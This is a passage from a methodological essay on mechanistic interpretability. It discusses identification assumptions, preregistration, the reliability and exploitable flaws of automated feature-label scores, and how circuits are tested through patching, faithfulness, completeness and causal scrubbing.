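In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, the neuron behind the masculine "el" could stand for "doctor" or for "male", because all doctors in the training data are men and all men are doctors. Two more readings also fit: the neuron might require both properties, or respond to either one. Their predictions are:

| Sentence about | "Doctor" | "Male" | Both needed | Either enough |
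|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man who is a doctor | active | active | active | active |
| a woman who is a nurse | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| a woman who is a doctor | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| a man who is a nurse | inactive | active | inactive | active |

The first two rows describe the only kinds of people in the training data, and all four readings agree on them. Each reading gives a different pattern for the last two rows, so two kinds of unfamiliar sentence are enough to separate all four.

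To test this, a researcher could write 50 sentences of each unfamiliar kind and count the neuron as active if it reaches half its average activation on male doctors. The "doctor" reading might pass if the neuron is active on at least 45 sentences about women doctors and at most 5 about male nurses. If it is active on about half of each, all four readings fail. This is quite possible because the model's training data included no such people, so it may handle them erratically.

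Lee and colleagues treat only the "doctor" reading as a sign of bias, since a "male" neuron would merely express the person's gender. But a "male" neuron may also be a sign of bias. Their starting sentence, "The doctor lost a stethoscope", does not give the doctor's gender, so if a "male" neuron is active on it, something earlier in the model must have supplied the gender, and that may have been the word "doctor". It may also have been the Spanish use of the masculine as a default, which would not show bias about doctors. Testing the same sentence with "visitor" instead of "doctor" would help distinguish these causes. The default is more likely if the neuron is active for visitors too, and the profession is more likely if it is active only for doctors.

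### Assumptions behind causal claims

Suppose that ablating the neuron makes "el" much less likely. A researcher can measure the size of the drop, but to conclude that the neuron supplies the gender, they must also assume that the ablation did not disturb another part of the model that supplies it. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions because they allow the evidence to identify a single cause.

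Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers rarely state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They describe a habit they call *validation metric substitution*, in which researchers report a good score, such as a large effect or a high faithfulness value, as support for a causal claim without saying what must be true for the score to support it.

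Their main evidence is an audit of ten papers from four branches of the field. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption directly, but three examined how sensitive their results were. Five papers fully substituted a score for the missing assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two did not do this and were mainly critiques of existing methods.

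A second audit, which covered 30 papers and used two coders, counted substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one. The coders agreed moderately on this question (kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu also stress that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly ever mention such a section. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from the ten papers, which are too few to show how common the problem is.

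Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether a claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions.
4. For each main assumption, test it, examine what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

Lin and Liu's example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The list of assumptions for it would include that the circuit contains every route by which the model finds the name, and that patching does not switch on other routes. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the second concern. That is harsh, since Wang and colleagues reported that other heads took over after an ablation. This evidence was relevant, although they did not present it as a test of an assumption.

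One objection is that authors would soon fill such sections with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept the risk and ask reviewers to look for real assumptions and real tests. A specific list of assumptions would at least help with Duhem's problem, because when a prediction fails, readers can see which ones might be false.

### Bars fixed in advance

McCann set four numerical thresholds before the analysis in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026). The first model was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to report how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested and whether they match. The explanation was a simplified copy of the trained model with a written role for each part. To see whether the explanation carried over, McCann aligned this copy with four more models, trained from different random starting points but with the same input and output weights.

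| Bar | Pass mark | First model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.000174: fail | 3 pass, 1 fails |
| Largest difference in weights | below 0.001 | 0: cannot fail | 0.26 to 0.30: all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996: cannot fail | 0.52 to 0.69: all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997: cannot fail | same measurement as the row above |

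The claim about the first model's behaviour narrowly failed. The claim that its explanation would also predict which parts matter in the other models failed by a wide margin, even though most of those models behaved almost identically. The behaviour threshold is meaningful, since the difference rose nearly a thousandfold when McCann deliberately blurred the first model's output for nesting depth.

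Three of the passes are uninformative, as McCann openly acknowledges. McCann originally planned to write the explanation by hand and predict the effects of interventions with a quick approximation. The approximation was so poor that its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five models. McCann then replaced it with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effect, apart from rounding, and replaced the handwritten explanation with the model itself. The pass mark stayed at 0.99, but the test could no longer fail. Fixing a pass mark in advance therefore offers little protection unless the procedure is fixed too.

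The failures led McCann to propose that separately trained models compute the same thing but with their internal directions rotated relative to one another. If so, applying a rotation should make an autoencoder trained on one model work on another. McCann tested this on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a public language model with about 70 million parameters. Without a rotation, the autoencoder reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant average would have at most of the layers tested. With a rotation, it captured 85% to 99% of their variation.

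Lakatos would have welcomed a repair that makes a new prediction, but this test was not very severe. In the small bracket model, random noise with the same overall statistics as the activations scored 94% to 98%, and rotated activations scored only slightly higher. A stricter comparison on Pythia tested whether individual features become active on the same tokens. Rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. The rotation accounts for part of the difference between the models, but much of it remains.

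### Narrowing a claim after the result

The easiest way to rescue a failed claim is to narrow its scope. Suppose a researcher predicts that a doctor feature will be active on at least 90% of passages that mention a doctor, and tests 50 passages each from news, novels, medical journals and web forums. The feature is active on 47, 46, 48 and 29 passages respectively, or 85% overall, so the claim fails. Without the forums, the figure is 94%. If the paper then describes a feature for "doctors in edited prose", readers will see a claim that passed comfortably.

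The narrower claim needs a test on new passages, as does any label changed to fit a result. With enough kinds of text to choose from, even a worthless claim will pass in one of them by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing in each kind, it has about a 40% chance of passing in at least one of ten.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses this practice, usually called hypothesising after the results are known. The standard remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish a dated plan with their hypothesis, analysis and pass mark before they collect or look at the data. They can still narrow the claim later, but anyone who compares the paper with the plan will see the change.

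Few interpretability studies have done this, but some that did reported clear failures. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested a prediction about the geometry of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Holonomy measures how far a pair of directions turns when carried around a tiny loop. Richards expected more holonomy when the loop followed two active features than when one of the two was inactive. The plan allowed four verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive, and undefined if the necessary comparison could not be made. Richards found significantly less holonomy, so the verdict was "falsified". Another prediction, about the order of three kinds of loop, was "undefined" because the three could not be matched for size.

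*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction with its outcome. Its authors had agreed beforehand on seven results that would refute their claims, and two of them occurred. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits, also fixed its thresholds beforehand.

A published plan lets readers check the results for themselves, even when authors judge their own predictions kindly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The study registered a range of expected scores for each of 12 tasks. The authors marked six predictions as falsified and six as partially confirmed, but all 12 results were above their ranges. For capitalising a word, a control task on which the method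 was expected to barely work, the range was 0 to 0.05 and the result was 0.473. Because the ranges are in the paper, readers can see that the "partially confirmed" predictions also missed, but by less.

Preregistration is weaker in AI research than in medical trials, where the data do not exist when researchers register the plan. An AI model already exists, so someone can run the experiment many times in private and register only the version that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the plan now and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They studied research that uses language models to label data. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce that finding on the next model in about 73% of cases. In their own preregistered trial, six of seven false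 findings disappeared.

Researchers could register a general claim, for example that language models of a certain kind contain attention heads that copy names, and then test it on a model trained later. They can't do this for a claim about one particular neuron, since the next model won't have that neuron. The nearest substitute is to test the claim on inputs created after it was registered, such as new passages written by another team.

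## Testing a feature label

A single autoencoder can produce more features than people could label and check by hand. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes autoencoders with roughly 16,000 and 131,000 features. Researchers therefore have one language model write each label from passages that strongly activate the feature, and a second model test it. The second model is given the label but not the activations, and predicts the feature's activations on passages not used to write the label. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

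Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Few labels scored well. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Huang and colleagues found that even the labels with the highest confidence were often wrong about when a neuron was active, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

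### Four kinds of score

Researchers have since developed several versions of the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four:

| Score | What the language model does with the label | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Correlation between predicted and true activations |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | How well it separates activating passages from others |
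| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | How well it separates correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Purity | Rates how well each passage fits the label, from 0 to 2 | Whether the passages that fit have the highest activations |

Suppose a doctor feature has the activations 0, 0, 9, 3, 0 on the five words "I called Dr Lee yesterday". A language model that knows only the label "doctors" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The simulation score is the correlation

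r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where aᵢ are the true activations, pᵢ the predictions, and ā and p̄ their averages, here 2.4 and 2. The top line comes to 66, and the two sums under the root are 61.2 and 80, so r = 66/√4896 = 0.94. If the model had put the 10 on "I" instead, the top line would be −24 and r would be −0.34. Predicting 1 instead of 10 on "Dr" would still give 0.94, because correlation ignores scale. A simulation score therefore measures whether the predictions rise and fall in the right places, not whether they have the right size.

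In practice, researchers pool the tokens from many passages, which allows a model to score well without knowing which words matter. Add a second passage of five words on which the feature is inactive throughout. A model that predicts 2.4 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second gets r = 0.44, although it has only told the two passages apart. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows how to separate the two kinds of success:

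r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. η and η̂ measure how much of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, lies between passages. In the example, all the variation in the predictions lies between passages, so η̂ = 1 and the first term vanishes, leaving r_b η = 1 × 0.44.

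Researchers often summarise the yes-or-no answers from detection and fuzzing as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others. In a test with 20 activating passages and 5 others, a model that always answers yes would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

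A single score can hide two opposite mistakes. *Precision* is the share of passages fitting the label that really activate the feature. *Recall* is the share of activating passages that fit the label. Suppose a feature responds to medical staff of all kinds and is active on 100 of 100,000 passages. Two possible labels might do as follows:

| | "Surgeons" | "Medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that fit the label | 20 | 1,000 |
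| Of these, passages that activate the feature | 19 | 98 |
| Precision | 95% | about 10% |
| Recall | 19% | 98% |

The feature is almost always active where the first label applies, but that label covers only a fifth of the feature's activity. The second label covers nearly all of the activity, but the feature is inactive on nine out of ten passages about medicine.

A careless detection test could give both labels nearly perfect scores. If it uses only the 15 strongest activating passages, and all of them happen to be about surgeons, "surgeons" looks perfect. "Medicine" scores well when researchers draw the non-activating passages at random. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these concerns medicine, so the label is rarely wrong about them, and its balanced accuracy is almost 99%. A blog post on scoring methods by the research group EleutherAI notes that simulation and similar scores favour recall, and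 that random counterexamples reveal little about precision. The problem grows as dictionaries get larger, because their features become rarer and more specific. Researchers can address it by choosing counterexamples that a too-broad label would get wrong, such as passages about hospitals and medicines that mention no staff.

A language model can also write new passages to fit the label, and researchers can then count how many activate the feature. This tests precision more directly, but it can miss part of what the feature does. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't". A model given the broad label "stop" might write only sentences with "don't", and the test would then miss that the feature is also active after "won't".

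Labels can also have low recall because a neuron responds to several different things. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use language models to sort a neuron's strongly activating texts into groups by meaning and write a separate label for each group. They found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Repeatedly revising the labels based on their scores raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in an early layer of the Llama model. But they score each label on its own group of texts, so good scores do not show that the labels together cover everything the neuron responds to. The number of groups also depends on how finely the method sorts the texts.

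### How much scores depend on the set-up

A score is only useful for comparing features if it stays roughly the same when researchers repeat the test. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this with autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In each experiment they scored around 250 features several times while changing either the source of the text, the random draw of activating passages, the language model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label.

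They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which compares how much scores differ between features with how much the same feature's score moves from one run to the next:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

If the variance is 0.02 between features and 0.06 within them, the ICC is 0.25, and most of the differences in a list of scores are noise. Van der Ben and colleagues regard values of 0.75 and above as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Their results, with Pythia first and Apertus second, were:

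| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label usually changed the scores little, except in fuzzing, which suggests that the other three scores depend mainly on the label's meaning. The effect of the random draw is more worrying, because there is no reason to prefer one draw over another. Every value in that row is poor, and for simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. The effect of changing the text is harder to interpret, because a feature may respond to something common in Wikipedia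 articles but rare in computer code, and its score should then differ. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text, where this explanation is weak.

On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, which hid the rises and falls in individual features' scores. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Researchers who choose the best-labelled features for closer study may therefore be choosing features that scored well by chance. Comparing the labels themselves did not reveal this instability, because they stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

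Researchers also use these scores to decide which type of autoencoder is better. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and found that the four set-up choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11%, against 50% for the source of text. The scores also did not consistently favor one type. The largest difference between two types was moderate on simulation and disappeared on fuzzing.

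The ICC is also low when all the features in a sample are about equally good, even if the test is fairly precise. In that case, a low ICC would not mean the test is imprecise, but the scores still would not help anyone rank the features, because they would differ so little. Van der Ben and colleagues also stress that they studied only whether scores are consistent. A perfectly consistent score could still measure something other than the quality of the label.

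### Rules that ignore the label

Chen tested that possibility by looking for ways to pass a scoring test without using the label. Chen mainly used fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores. A typical run contains 20 activating passages and 5 others, each with some tokens marked. A language model reads the label and judges whether the marked tokens fit it.

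The flaw is that the software marks more tokens in non-activating passages than in activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number at random. It bases this number on how many tokens in the activating passages are active at all, including those below the 30% threshold. In one run, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so anyone who noticed this could have answered all 25 items correctly from the number of marks alone.

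Under Chen's rule, the answer is yes unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating passages. Across 1,001 runs covering 500 random features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that were given the labels. The rule has an advantage because Chen supplies the number of marks. Under a second rule, which does not need that number, the answer is yes whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, the second rule scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the comparison between the two was inconclusive.

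In other tests, the answers can be guessed from the position of a token or the order of the passages. Neuronpedia's stored examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so predicting activity only on the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.73. The files that Bills and colleagues published list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest scores 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations with the labels.

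These results do not show that the language models used such shortcuts. GPT-4 was not given the order of the files, and the two language models behind the Neuronpedia scores did not seem to count marks. Chen also rebuilt the fuzzing runs so that the marks carried no information. The counting rule then fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of a Llama model that had been one of the original judges changed by only 0.001, so that model had evidently relied on the text. Still, if a rule that ignores the label can reach 0.969, a score of 0.838 on the same items is not by itself evidence that the label is right.

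Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence. The score must beat the best rule that ignores the label, and it must stop beating that rule when the language model is given the wrong label. The second condition is usually checked by shuffling the labels, so that each feature is scored with a label written for another. Chen did this on 49 features, using new passages of 64 tokens cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. These scores are lower than many published ones, but they are better evidence because almost all of each score disappears when the labels are shuffled. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 out of 0.331, also came from picking out the right tokens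 within passages.

Outscoring a shuffled label is still a weak test. In the earlier example, a label from an unrelated feature, such as "rivers", would score very poorly, so "surgeons" and "medicine" would both outscore it. Shuffling shows that a label carries some information about the feature, but testing whether it is the best description requires comparing it with closely related alternatives. A good score also doesn't show that the model under study learned the feature, since autoencoders with random features can score almost as well.

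It is less clear whether the giveaways have led to wrong conclusions about which features or dictionaries are best. Chen found that Jev ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on the flawed examples and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test found no evidence that the flaw had distorted the ranking. In the one published comparison that Chen could rescore, the larger of two Gemma Scope dictionaries had scored 0.03 higher, and removing the giveaway changed the gap by 0.004. So Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong. But the preregistered test was weak. When Chen planted a misleading cue in the examples for about half the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 trials. Rankings that pass the test could also still be unreliable for the reason van der Ben and colleagues give, which is that they depend on which passages the researchers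 happened to draw.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

If Cammarata is right that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, a short label should fit nearly every neuron. He estimates that about 7% more have two related functions, and that researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The figure corresponding to his 90% was 1.7% in OpenAI's 2023 project, but that project used a different model, weaker tools and different definitions, so the comparison cannot show how much the neurons themselves differ.

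The 90% figure is hard to test because "one main job" has no fixed meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and steam engines. Each neuron could be counted as having one job or several. Liu and colleagues' finding of five groups of meaning per Llama neuron may therefore not contradict Cammarata's claim of one main job. Cammarata considers the exact number unimportant and included one because early readers wanted something concrete.

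He also reports that when a tool flags "unrelated" activity in the Titanic neuron, the neuron is often detecting that the word "boat" comes next. This could be a real discovery, or it could be like the explanations Popper heard from Adler, which fit any new case. Testing the neuron on new passages would show which. If it predicts "boat", it should be active before the word in sentences unrelated to the Titanic, and inactive in similar sentences that continue differently.

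The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues provides results that are easier to check. AI agents experimented on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers evaluated in three ways:

- A language model with the description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and then put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
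- Language models used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result has the weakness of all tests against random text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1% of passages, and the 5% error rate is the same for those passages as for the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the language model would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 4,950, so its precision would be only 16%. The real figure could be much better or worse, depending on where the errors fall, and only tests on related counterexamples would reveal it. The third result shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron very strongly, but a description of only one of several things the neuron responds to could do the same.

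The second result is the most impressive. It weights errors by how much they affect the model's output, so a description gets no credit for predicting activations that make no difference. It covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue have most of the effect. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

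That defence depends on the model and on which neurons one counts. inneratom-ai points out that the sparsity figures all come from one model, whose layers divide most of their neurons into groups called experts and use only some of the groups for each token. The experiment left untouched one group that is always in use. With that group included, the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, which makes the result less striking but does not overturn it.

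Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* what text the results come from. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions need to hold on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, random gibberish, odd tokens known to disrupt models, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Like Chen's counting rule, this comparison shows how much one can predict without the explanation.

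Some researchers object to the conclusions drawn from the claim more than to the measurements. Neel Nanda thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK. *Media Monitor* reports that he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is no easier to test than Cammarata's, since nobody has defined a unit of understanding. Both could be right, because a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question.

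The evidence so far supports the claim that, in at least one large model, short descriptions predict the strong activations of many neurons well enough to stand in for much of what those activations contribute. This is narrower than the claim that "neurons are already clean". To test the 90% figure, people outside Goodfire would have to label a random sample of neurons, using a fixed definition of "one job" and a fixed cut-off for weak activations. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of this claim.

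### When a feature is active and what it does

All four scores test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and none tests what the feature does to the model's output. A label for the "John" neuron could get a perfect detection score without mentioning that the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". A feature may also be active on every mention of a doctor without affecting anything the model writes.

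Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons seem simpler when we look at their effects. They examined what each neuron's fixed pattern contributes to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron that is active in several unrelated contexts may therefore contribute one recognisable thing in each. This supports Goodfire's general picture but is independent of Cammarata's claim.

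Some practical uses depend on claims about when a neuron is active, and others on claims about its effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their activating passages, their automatic labels and their contribution to the output. They tested the neurons as detectors of harmful text, which only requires them to be active at the right times. The neurons generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, where researchers add a neuron's pattern to change what the model writes, the neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. The steering result provides evidence about the neurons' effects, which a detection score cannot.

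A label meant to cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output should state the two separately, for instance "active on references to doctors; makes medical words more likely". Held-out text can test the first claim, but testing the second requires intervening on the feature.

### What to report with a score

Chen and van der Ben and colleagues both end with recommendations for reporting, and their lists complement each other. Chen wants to know what a test could reward besides the label, and van der Ben and colleagues want to know how much of the score is luck. A report on a "doctors" label that met both concerns, and also separated precision from recall, might look like this, with invented numbers for a detection test:

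| Figure | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the feature's own label | 0.84 | The result itself |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.61 | The items may give away the answers |
| Score with another feature's label | 0.52 | The scoring model may not need the label |
| Range over ten random draws | 0.78 to 0.89 | One draw may be lucky |
| Score on a second source of text | 0.80 | The label may hold for one kind of text only |
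| Recall, including weak activations | 71% | The label may be too narrow |
| Precision on other medical passages | 64% | The label may be too broad |

For a simulation score, the report should also give the part that comes from picking out tokens within passages.

Readers also need to know what text was used, how long the passages were, which models wrote and scored the labels, and what instructions those models were given. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's short examples and 0.331 on Chen's longer ones, so comparing the two scores directly would be misleading. A small omission can also make a comparison invalid. Text given to a language model often needs a special token at the start. When Chen left it out while recomputing activations for Neuronpedia's examples, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.082, compared with 0.978 when the token was included.

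## Testing a circuit by intervention

Since 2022, the standard practice case for testing circuits has been a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It performs indirect object identification, which means naming the person who receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The usual measure of success is the gap between the model's scores for the two names. In GPT-2 small the gap averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Researchers still use the task, although GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with the published circuit.

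### Patching one part at a time

In patching, researchers call the run on the original sentence the clean run, and the run on the version with other names the corrupted run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching part k as

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with aₖ from the clean run) − F(corrupted run),

where aₖ is the part's activation and F is the measure of success, here the gap. If the gap is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching one head, that head's effect is 1.2.

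Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the gap falls. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both supply the name and either is enough. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the whole gap back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one removes the gap, but restoring only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss important parts.

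Wang and colleagues used a refined version called path patching, which changes what one part sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. They began at the output and found three heads, called Name Mover Heads, that directly raised the gap, and two that lowered it. They then found four heads that influence where the Name Mover Heads attend, and continued backwards from there.

### Faithfulness

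Patching finds candidate parts. To test the circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. A common score is

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where M is the full model, C the circuit alone, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If the full model has a gap of 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.6/3.0 = 0.87.

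Wang and colleagues also reported 87%, but they did not subtract a baseline. Their circuit's gap was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. In the invented example, leaving out the baseline barely changes the score, giving 3.1/3.5 = 0.89. But if the fully ablated model still had a gap of 2.5, the score would be 0.89 without the baseline and only 0.6 with it.

Averages can also hide errors. If the model's gaps on two sentences are 3 and 4, and the circuit's are 5 and 2, both average 3.5 and the circuit seems to match the model perfectly. Comparing the gaps sentence by sentence would show that the circuit is off by 2 on each one.

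### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. A circuit that includes only the first route reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A researcher can expose the omission by removing that route from both the circuit and the model. The model still answers correctly even though nothing is left of the circuit.

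A circuit is *complete* if removing any set K of its parts leaves the circuit and the full model with similar gaps, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. Even counting only whole heads, a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads with the same role. They then searched for the largest mismatch by adding one part at a time to K. They found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire gap. Most of the sets they found mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say why these sets mattered.

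They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that lower the gap. It was more faithful than the main circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model. But removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, so comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

*Minimality* checks for the opposite fault, which is including parts that do nothing. For each part v, there should be some set K for which removing both v and K affects the circuit clearly differently from removing K alone. Every part of the circuit passed, but the test was lenient. The smallest effects were around 1% of the model's gap, and the researchers could choose a favourable K for each part.

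### Causal scrubbing

These scores don't depend on what the parts are supposed to do, so a circuit with the right heads would get the same faithfulness score even if every description of those heads were wrong. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) tests the descriptions too. It turns an explanation into a list of swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then makes all the swaps at once.

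In their example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and a later part combines the answers. Part C does not matter. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4). The first number is again greater than 3, so the swap should be harmless.
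3. Replace B's activation with one from another input whose second number is greater than 3.
4. Replace C's activation with one from a random input.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

If A also passes on the exact size of the first number, and the network uses it, performance will drop. The test therefore checks whether each part contributes the stated information and nothing else that matters. Chan and colleagues take replacements from other inputs instead of using zeros or averages because they are testing whether certain information is irrelevant, not whether the network would work with the part missing.

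A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to the standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. For example, they help it predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. In this explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then looks for a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies the token it finds.

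In a small two-layer model, feeding activations from unrelated text into the induction heads raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers. The claim about what the heads copy scored 90%, the claim about what they match against scored 79%, and the claim about what they search with scored 51%. Tested together, the three claims scored 35%, an error of about 0.194.

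The researchers then revised their explanation, which raised the score to 62% when they allowed for the average behaviour of other first-layer heads and to 76% when they let the heads use the last three tokens. They reached 91% by leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed, but this made the explanation less specific about those heads. A more specific version scored 86%. An explanation that permits no swaps would score 100%, so a high score means little unless the explanation also rules something out, much as Popper required of theories.

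It is also unclear what counts as a good score. In a later comment on the original post, one of its authors regretted thinking he could interpret the numbers and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Another comment describes the results for the indirect object circuit as mediocre. An explanation of a model that checks whether brackets are balanced recovered 72% of performance, yet the scrubbed model predicted worse than a fixed guess based on how often the brackets were balanced.

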